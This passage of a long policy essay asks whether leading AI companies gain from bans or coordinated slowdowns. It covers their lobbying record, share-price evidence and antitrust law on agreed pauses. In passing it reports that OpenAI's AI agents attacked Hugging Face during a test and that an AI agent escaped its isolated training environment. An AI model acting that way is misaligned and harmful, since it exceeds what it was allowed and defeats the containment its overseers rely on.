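Mehta's further proposals include a waiting period before officials may join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and rule-making panels with members from outside the industry. Nobody has tested these on an AI regulator. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules alone would do much, and many thought there was little anyone could do directly about officials adopting the companies' worldview.

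Mehta also worries that a government could use its safety powers to punish companies it dislikes. An agency under the president's close control might resist Anthropic's lobbying and still favour one of its competitors. Judicial review would help prevent this too, as would requiring the agency to apply the same published test to every company.

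## Have the leading companies supported or opposed bans?

The motive claim is that the leading companies want a limit on AI because it would protect them, which is different from saying that they might influence a ban they never wanted. For outright bans, the public record gives the motive claim almost no support. None of the five leading American developers has backed a ban on superintelligence. Their positions on licences, pauses and slowdowns have varied between companies and over time.

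| Company | Licences or a new regulator | Pause letter (2023) | SB 1047 (2024) | Call for a superintelligence ban (2025) | Slowdown (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for licences in 2023 | Altman criticised it | Opposed | Altman did not sign | Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits |
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed mandatory tests in 2026 | Leaders did not sign | Cautious support after amendments | Amodei did not sign | Amodei proposed pacing |
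| Google DeepMind | Google preferred existing agencies | Google's chief executive doubted it could work | Google opposed | Hassabis did not sign | Hassabis backed Amodei's call |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist opposed licensing research | Its chief AI scientist rejected it | Opposed | Zuckerberg did not sign | Zuckerberg signed the voluntary White House accord |
| xAI | Musk wanted a regulator | Musk signed | Musk supported | Musk did not sign | Musk backed Amodei's call |

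The table mostly records what executives said, and their employees often disagreed with them.

### Licences and pauses in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He said the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source projects. Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that an international inspectorate should oversee the most capable systems. They also raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. This was a kind of pacing, raised more than three years before Amodei championed the idea. They rejected a halt, which they thought would require something like global surveillance and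 might fail even then.

OpenAI asked for a licence requirement on future models but sought lighter rules for the ones it was selling. That same month, Altman said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, though he took this back within days. Time magazine later reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the Act's high-risk category.

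Some other leaders did not share Altman's enthusiasm for a licensing agency. Google told the US Commerce Department in June 2023 that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating research would be counterproductive, and accused the companies asking for it of seeking regulatory capture. Musk did want a regulator, which he compared to a referee. The responses from Google and LeCun suggest that two of the largest companies did not expect licensing to protect the leading companies as a group.

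Leading figures in AI disagreed about the March 2023 pause letter. Musk signed it, as did a few researchers at Google DeepMind. Altman said that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, doubted that a pause could work without governments. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. Anthropic's leaders did not sign.

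Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay that a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then". He wrote that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. He compared that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, and it lets him support a slowdown now without conceding that he was wrong in 2023. But he published it three years later, when Anthropic had far more to protect, so it doesn't establish his motives in 2023.

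### SB 1047 and political money

In 2024 the companies had to respond to a bill that had a real chance of becoming law, California's SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and undergo yearly audits. The state could have sued them for serious harm. The bill was closer to mandatory safety standards than to a licence, since no agency would have had to approve a model before its release.

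OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Musk supported the bill, though he called the decision tough and xAI was building models large enough to be covered. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies signed a letter supporting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

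In July Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency from the bill and to let the state sue only after harm had occurred or was imminent. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A critic could cite this as evidence for the process claim, because a leading developer helped to rewrite a rule that would bind it. However, the changes weakened the rule for every company and did not obviously hurt Anthropic's competitors.

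Most of the large developers opposed SB 1047, as did many startups and their investors, including Andreessen Horowitz. If the bill had protected large developers from competition, they should have supported it and the startups should have opposed it. Both groups may have been right about their own interests. The large developers would have faced audits and lawsuits immediately, while startups that built on Meta's open models feared that Meta would stop releasing them.

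The companies and their executives have since spent heavily on elections. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that he and Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta set up funds of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more safeguards. Earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Amodei, by contrast, campaigned that June against a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. He describes this in a passage of the November essay that Mowshowitz quotes.

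These donations are better evidence of what people want than testimony is, because testimony costs nothing. Brockman and Meta paid to prevent rules such as mandatory reporting and safety standards, the kind that critics accuse the leading companies of using to keep out competitors. Brockman gave his own money, so it shows what he expected but not necessarily what OpenAI expected. Anthropic's donation fits the critics' account better because it supported candidates who would regulate its industry, but it could also reflect concern about safety, which was part of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

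### The call for a ban and the companies' own promises

None of the five companies' heads signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though at least one member of OpenAI's technical staff did. A missing signature is weak evidence by itself, since an executive might dislike the wording or avoid petitions altogether. But Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Unlike the 2025 call, that statement did not ask for any limit on what their companies were building.

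Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest to supporting a general halt. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would back a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Nobody expected that condition to be met, so his answer did not commit Google DeepMind to a pause.

Some companies had also promised to stop on their own under certain conditions, but competition has weakened those promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safety measures. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

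### June to September 2026

Four months after dropping that commitment, Anthropic began to discuss a joint pause. On 4 June it published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on the possibility that AI systems will soon design and train their own successors. Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. According to Quartz, the company did not call for an immediate pause by one developer alone, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that Anthropic wanted rules on what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it.

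Some readers took this as a stronger demand than it was. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as calling on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily stop, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is awkward, but while a warning that the company's models may soon improve themselves could impress investors, talk of halting development could frighten them.

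Six days later Amodei published his plan for aviation-style testing. That day, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. These came in August, when Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement has since gathered 1,386 signatures. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, wrote beside his signature that a slowdown would work only internationally and that a bad one could make things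 worse. Amodei signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to The AI Daily Brief. The AI Daily Brief also noted the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

That complaint had some merit, but the signatories had asked only for tools, not a slowdown, so the companies could endorse the statement without giving anything up.

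OpenAI began writing about its own pace on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was concerned about a July incident in which a group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. It was also concerned about early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later. It may have strengthened the model's safeguards in that time, but any slowdown it intended did not delay its most important product for long.

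By 11 September, Altman was talking to his staff about a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei published his first essay on pacing at about the same time. Altman and Musk had both backed it by 12 September (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis also endorsed it. Within days, the heads of four of the five companies had publicly said that AI development should slow down, something they had not said together in 2023.

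Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. Both reasons would worry people with no financial stake in AI companies, but his conditions were more favorable to shareholders, since he expected a coordinated slowdown to preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead in AI.

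### The response to the Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, less than two weeks after these endorsements. Its pause on advanced systems, described in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), would have given the executives a slowdown that bound every American competitor at once. None of the five companies appears to have taken a formal position on the bill.

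Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that on the day the sponsors presented the bill, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to take a different kind of action. Altman told the Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Six days later, most of the same companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

A company's silence about a bill with little chance of passing is weaker evidence than a letter of opposition would be, because the company gains nothing by attacking a popular senator over a bill that Congress will probably ignore. Still, a company that expected to profit from the pause and the charters that followed it would have had a reason to support them publicly, even if only to improve the next version of the bill.

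### The essays of 30 November

The two companies made their most specific proposals on the same day. In his essay, Amodei set out principles for a federal law, including the speed limit on AI that improves itself, and announced a delay at Anthropic. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

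Altman and Brockman went further than OpenAI had before, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. If OpenAI concluded that control was impossible, this commitment would have the same practical result as a ban. But OpenAI would be the judge of whether control was possible. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay names no first limit, inspector or penalty. Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praise commercial competition for preventing a concentration of power.

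Amodei still considered a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology will do great good. He also believed that people can build it safely, but said that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

Neither essay supports a ban like the one Sanders proposed. Amodei would let every company keep improving its models at a supervised speed, and Altman and Brockman would let companies pass each limit once they had earned the right to. Amodei also rejects a pause, which the Sanders–Casar bill includes, so Anthropic's position on that part of the bill is clear enough without a formal statement.

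### The delays that companies say they accepted

Talk of slowing down would be worth little if nobody slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they did.

OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. Outsiders cannot easily check the size of that setback. It may have been smaller than usual, because OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui reports that Astra was so popular that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. Pausing training could have freed some chips to serve paying customers, offsetting part of the loss.

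According to Constantin, besides delaying its next model by six weeks, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the software that detects dangerous requests, which delayed some product launches. More than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, are moving from making models more capable to safety and security work. This may set the company back more than the other two steps, because it competes for a small number of expert researchers.

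The six-week delay that Amodei called "very substantial" looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent speed. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), METR reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the doubled rate, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the old rate.

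Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced comparable delays. On 29 November, the day before the two essays appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Hassabis had endorsed a slowdown in September, but his company was evidently still using the method that Amodei most wanted to slow.

Mowshowitz, who follows the companies closely and wants stricter limits than they do, doubts that Anthropic has put its mission first as often as Amodei suggests. Amodei wrote that the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. A company could present a delay as a sacrifice even if a shortage of computing power or staff would have held up the training run anyway.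 Amodei denies that any specific incident caused Anthropic's delay, but outsiders don't know what the company's schedule would otherwise have been.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit had also organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed in 2023. The new statement's signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing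 winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, addressed them (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

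These events complicate Erickson's account, in which Anthropic's investors fund a movement that wants the same rules as Anthropic. At least part of that movement wants rules that Anthropic rejects, and has said so at an especially bad time for the company. In Yandle's terms, many of the Baptists have stopped treating Anthropic as one of them. This makes it harder to dismiss calls for a ban as indirect lobbying by Anthropic. The company could still be seeking protection, since bootleggers and Baptists can disagree about the details of a law they both support.

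The criticism suggests another motive for the November announcements. Nolan presents the waiting period in Amodei's essay as an attempt to address some of these concerns. A company that depends on researchers who care about safety may accept a delay to keep them, whether or not the delay affects its competitors. Similarly, Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

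### Reading a company's interest from its conduct

All five companies have either opposed a ban on superintelligence or declined to support one. The simplest explanation for a company opposing a rule is that it expects to lose by it, so their record counts against the theory that such a ban would benefit them. However, executives can be wrong about their interests, or oppose a profitable ban on principle. Amodei's objection, for example, is based on his fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first, rather than on Anthropic's revenue.

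But a company that opposes a ban may still want a milder restriction. In the earlier quota example, the two companies would profit from a quota of 20 and lose from a quota of 10, so they could sincerely oppose the quota of 10 while lobbying for 20. Similarly, since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have rejected a halt but asked for a controlled slowdown. Their opposition to bans therefore doesn't rebut the charge that a slowdown would protect them.

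Offers to stop if everyone else stops are also hard to interpret. In the advertising example, both companies earned more when neither advertised, so a company that cared only about money would accept a law against advertising. A company that cared only about safety would also accept a mutual pause, but would refuse to pause alone if it expected a more reckless competitor to take the lead. Either kind of company would say what Hassabis said at Davos and what Anthropic wrote in its June report.

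A leading company that wanted only to protect itself would ask for federal rules that overrode state laws and shielded approved companies from lawsuits. Amodei argues against both, even though either would save Anthropic money. This is the best evidence in the essays that he is sincere. He also hopes to preserve commercial advantage and the American lead, which is evidence against his sincerity, though an executive who wanted competitors to join a slowdown would have to promise them something similar.

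Each company has also proposed a limit that fits what it already does. Anthropic wants the law to require embedded evaluators and a waiting period, both of which it has adopted. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which it already tracks, and it has published its own scores. Kaplan's objections to that measure came from Anthropic. These proposals resemble the pattern that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company turns its own practice into a standard and leaves its competitors to catch up. The cause could also be innocent, since people tend to recommend the methods they know.

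Market position does not predict the companies' views very well. OpenAI was ahead in 2023 when it asked for licences, and Anthropic was at or near the front in 2026 when it asked for pacing, as the critics would expect. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while it was still a leader, and Musk supported a pause, SB 1047 and the 2026 slowdown while xAI was trying to catch up. A critic can attribute all of these positions to self-interest by saying that a leading company supports a limit to stay ahead, a trailing company supports one to gain time to catch up, and a company that opposes one expects to lose from it. Because this explanation fits any position a company takes, it does not help much in predicting what a particular limit would do.

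A better test may come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly better model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will have accepted a loss that is difficult to explain as strategy.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Share prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' motives, because investors bet their own money on how a limit will affect profits. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. That added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value. The rise alone doesn't show that investors think pacing will entrench Anthropic.

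Trading during the rest of the week contradicts this conclusion. The shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), before anyone outside the company had read the essay. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they were recovering from a low of $73.85, below the offer price of $83. More than half of the recovery from that low came before the announcement.

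A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), attributes the rise in Anthropic's share price that Monday morning to rumours of strong sales and a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu that its annualised revenue would grow by about 10% in November, from $81 billion at the end of October. The report does not mention the delay. OpenAI's essay also appeared that day, so even if news about pacing caused the rise, investors might have been responding to the chance of an industry-wide agreement and not to Anthropic's own plans.

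Economists try to separate such influences with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of prices, and subtract the expected movement from the actual one on the day of the news. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally moved one for one with the index, the index would not explain 14.4 percentage points of their rise. But the same calculation leaves 8.7 points unexplained on the Friday, when there was no announcement. The shares had traded for only six days before the essay appeared, too few to estimate how they normally moved with the market.

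The test would be more informative if it included other companies' shares. If pacing raised rivals' costs, Anthropic's shares should rise on such news while those of weaker developers fell. If it saved all the leaders the expense of racing, their shares should rise together. In either case, chip makers' shares should fall if investors expected much less training. They rose on 30 November, which suggests investors did not expect a serious slowdown, although the whole market was up. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so an AI rule would affect their share prices only slightly.

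Nobody appears to have published an event study of an AI ban or pause, and one would be difficult. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Sanders introduced his bill. Even if it had, their price would have moved little because the bill was unlikely to pass. If a ban would halve Anthropic's value, and the bill's introduction raised the chance of a ban from 1% to 2%, the shares should fall by about 0.5%. That is too little to detect in a stock that sometimes moves by more than 10% in a day.

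## Is an agreed slowdown among AI companies a cartel?

In September 2026 Amodei called on frontier developers to coordinate on how fast they improve their models, and the heads of three competing companies publicly agreed. Economists call a group of competitors that agree to limit supply a cartel, and American law forbids most such agreements. The charge of entrenchment can therefore also be a legal one, and critics have made it against both the companies' dealings with one another and their request for permission to coordinate. A ban imposed by Congress would be lawful, though it might have some of a cartel's economic effects.

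### The engineers' defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few types as illegal "per se", which means the companies can't argue that their agreement was justified. Agreements to restrict output are usually illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause might be as well, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

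Even under the rule of reason, companies may not be able to defend an agreement by arguing that competition makes their industry dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do worse work and so endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court noted that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm, and said that an industry that wants special treatment should ask Congress for it.

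Amodei's case for pacing resembles the engineers' defence because he argues that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers would first have to consider the risk of years of litigation and, if the company lost, of paying three times the damage it caused.

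Antitrust authorities have previously pursued agreements that restrict products nobody sells yet, as an AI pause would. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The car makers in these cases allegedly held back a safer technology, while AI companies say they want to hold back a dangerous one, but this difference would not matter to a court that refused to consider safety at all.

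### Why the companies want to act together

A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, and a 60-day wait at each new model might erase its lead. Anthropic argued in its June report that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it wanted. Felstead adds that the 2023 pause letter failed because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

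Members of ordinary cartels also have an incentive to cheat. In the earlier quota example, two companies each earned 1,012.5 when both held their output to 22.5. If one secretly raised its output to 33.75, its profit would rise to about 1,139 and the other's would fall to about 759. Cartel members therefore watch one another and punish cheating, and developers who agreed to pause would need to do the same. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. An enforceable pause would therefore be easier to challenge in court than a vague one.

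The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme and then considers a statute, and the table adds an exemption.

| Arrangement | What binds each company | Position under antitrust law |
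|---|---|---|
| A company pauses by itself | Its own decision | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Its contract with the auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement | Their promises to one another | High risk, possibly illegal per se |
| Companies sign the same agreement after Congress exempts it | Their promises to one another | Lawful within the terms of the exemption |
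| Congress orders every frontier developer to pause | The statute | Problem largely disappears |

Anthropic's six-week delay belongs in the first row if Anthropic did not arrange it with a competitor. Altman and Brockman's proposal that developers agree on capability limits would belong in the third row if the companies carried it out without a law.

### Asking Congress for a limit

A company that obeys a statute has not conspired with anyone. The Sherman Act is a statute, so Congress can pass another one that requires conduct the Sherman Act would otherwise forbid. A treaty such as MIRI's would work the same way once Congress wrote it into American law, because each government would then be ordering the companies in its territory to comply.

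A limit on supply may affect customers in the same way whether companies agree on it privately or a government imposes it. In the early 1940s California kept part of its raisin crop off the market to raise the price. The state grew almost all the raisins that Americans ate, so buyers across the country paid more. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court assumed that the programme would have been illegal if the growers had organised it by private agreement, but upheld it because the state had imposed it.

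Competitors may also lobby together for such a law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), Pennsylvania truckers sued the railroads over a publicity campaign that helped persuade the governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. Stigler studied the same rivalry. The Court ruled for the railroads, holding that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from seeking government action together, even if they hope it will hurt a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore campaign jointly for a ban out of pure self-interest without breaking the law. That their lobbying is legal does not disprove the claim that they are acting out of self-interest.

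The protection covers asking for a rule, but not everything companies might do to get one. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had together refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Developers who jointly stopped training until Congress passed a pacing bill would be in a similar position. In 1988 the Court also refused to protect a maker of steel conduit (tubing for electrical wires) that had packed a private standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the standard. AI companies that write technical standards together run the same risk if they use the standards to exclude a competitor.

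Informal approval from officials does not help much either. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued in part that the federal government had known of their scheme and gone along with it, but in 1940 the Supreme Court held that this tacit approval gave them no immunity. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. If they discussed release dates at those meetings, the president's support for the accord would probably not protect them.

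### The request for an exemption

In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to explain how much AI companies could coordinate on safety under existing antitrust law. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The companies still had no exemption in September, when Amodei's first pacing essay drew much more attention to the subject.

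In that essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in the companies' discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

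Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that on 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned whether companies really wanted more safety regulation when they were also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. The two requests overlap, because companies would not need permission to set their own limits if Congress set them. But legislation can take years, and a company that fears an accident within months could sincerely want both. Ferguson would have more reason for suspicion if the companies lobbied hard for the exemption and stopped pushing for regulation. In his November outline, Amodei asks Congress to write the limits into law, which is evidence against that suspicion.

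Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a congressional hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, because they could collude and stifle competition. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports his remarks and also reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, asking why the industry's leaders would want rules that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

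By early October the companies were apparently asking for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for certain conversations. The companies may have concluded that talks were useless if they could not act on them, or some may have wanted more than Amodei did. Either way, the broader request made the administration's "moat-digging" charge more plausible.

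Trump's remark and his administration's are hard to combine into one account of the companies' interests, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies would do little to protect them from competitors. The two remarks are compatible if Trump meant strict government rules and his administration meant limits that the companies would choose for themselves. In that case, the administration's charge has little bearing on a ban.

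A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general took a position between those of the companies and the White House. They urged Congress to legislate on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competitive pressure, according to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026). They were therefore objecting to an exemption, not to limits in general.

State attorneys general could also sue over a slowdown that Washington had approved. They can bring their own cases under federal antitrust law, and Felstead notes that a decision by federal agencies not to prosecute does not bind them. Such a decision does not bind customers either, so a company that joined an AI pause could also face lawsuits from its own subscribers. Amodei's waiver would therefore need an act of Congress to be of much use.

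### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued before any slowdown had begun. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, they filed a proposed class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, better known as xAI). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. No court appears to have ruled on their claims by early December.

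Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs argue that when the chief competitors agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, paid subscriptions become less valuable, which harms consumers.

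The plaintiffs would first have to prove an agreement. Companies can reach one without signing anything or meeting in private. In a 1939 case about cinema tickets, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had each received the same proposal, knew that the others had received it too, and went along with it. Amodei's essay was a public proposal, and three competitors endorsed it within hours. Altman's remark that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption could also help the plaintiffs.

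But the film distributors changed their contracts, whereas an executive can praise an essay without slowing any work down. In September Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators, and he said that some coordination would need government support. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they have since delayed some work, but each gave its own reasons, and the delays differed in length and kind. On 30 November the two companies published proposals for different limits, and within days Kaplan criticised OpenAI's. That doesn't look like a working cartel, though the plaintiffs could reply that cartels often quarrel over terms.

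Damages would also be difficult to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. The loss would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. That is small for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. A court order forbidding further coordination might matter more.

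The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for AI regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The complaint is therefore not an argument against a government ban. Subscribers would lose at least as much from a government pause as from a private one of the same length, but the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing on a pause among themselves.

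### Talks, guidance or an exemption

In their October article for Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao, who had called the request a ruse, proposed their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They evidently think that companies can discuss safety without immunity. If they are right, the exemption would mainly help companies do more than talk, such as agree to hold back products. This supports their suspicion about the broad request that Law360 described. It is a weaker argument against a narrow waiver, which a company may request simply because its lawyers are nervous.

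Some antitrust lawyers also think the companies have more freedom than they suggest. Evan Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues that several existing legal routes allow joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets competitors who register a joint research venture avoid triple damages. Anthropic and Google could use it to study together how to detect deception in their models. But the law generally doesn't protect agreements to limit members' research outside the venture, so it would do little to help with a pause.

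For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts this question and published their answers anonymously in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety at all. This expert thought that such balancing was beyond the agencies' expertise, and that accepting safety as a justification could lead them to accept many other social and economic aims. An unnamed panel chosen by a lobby group doesn't represent the whole profession, but it is striking that most of its members opposed an exemption in a forum run for business.

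A third expert opposed the exemption, saying the major developers had shown that they could not be relied on to protect the public. This expert concluded that the government should regulate AI in advance with binding rules rather than rely on an agreement among the companies. Sacks and Erickson similarly distrusted the companies but reached the opposite conclusion.

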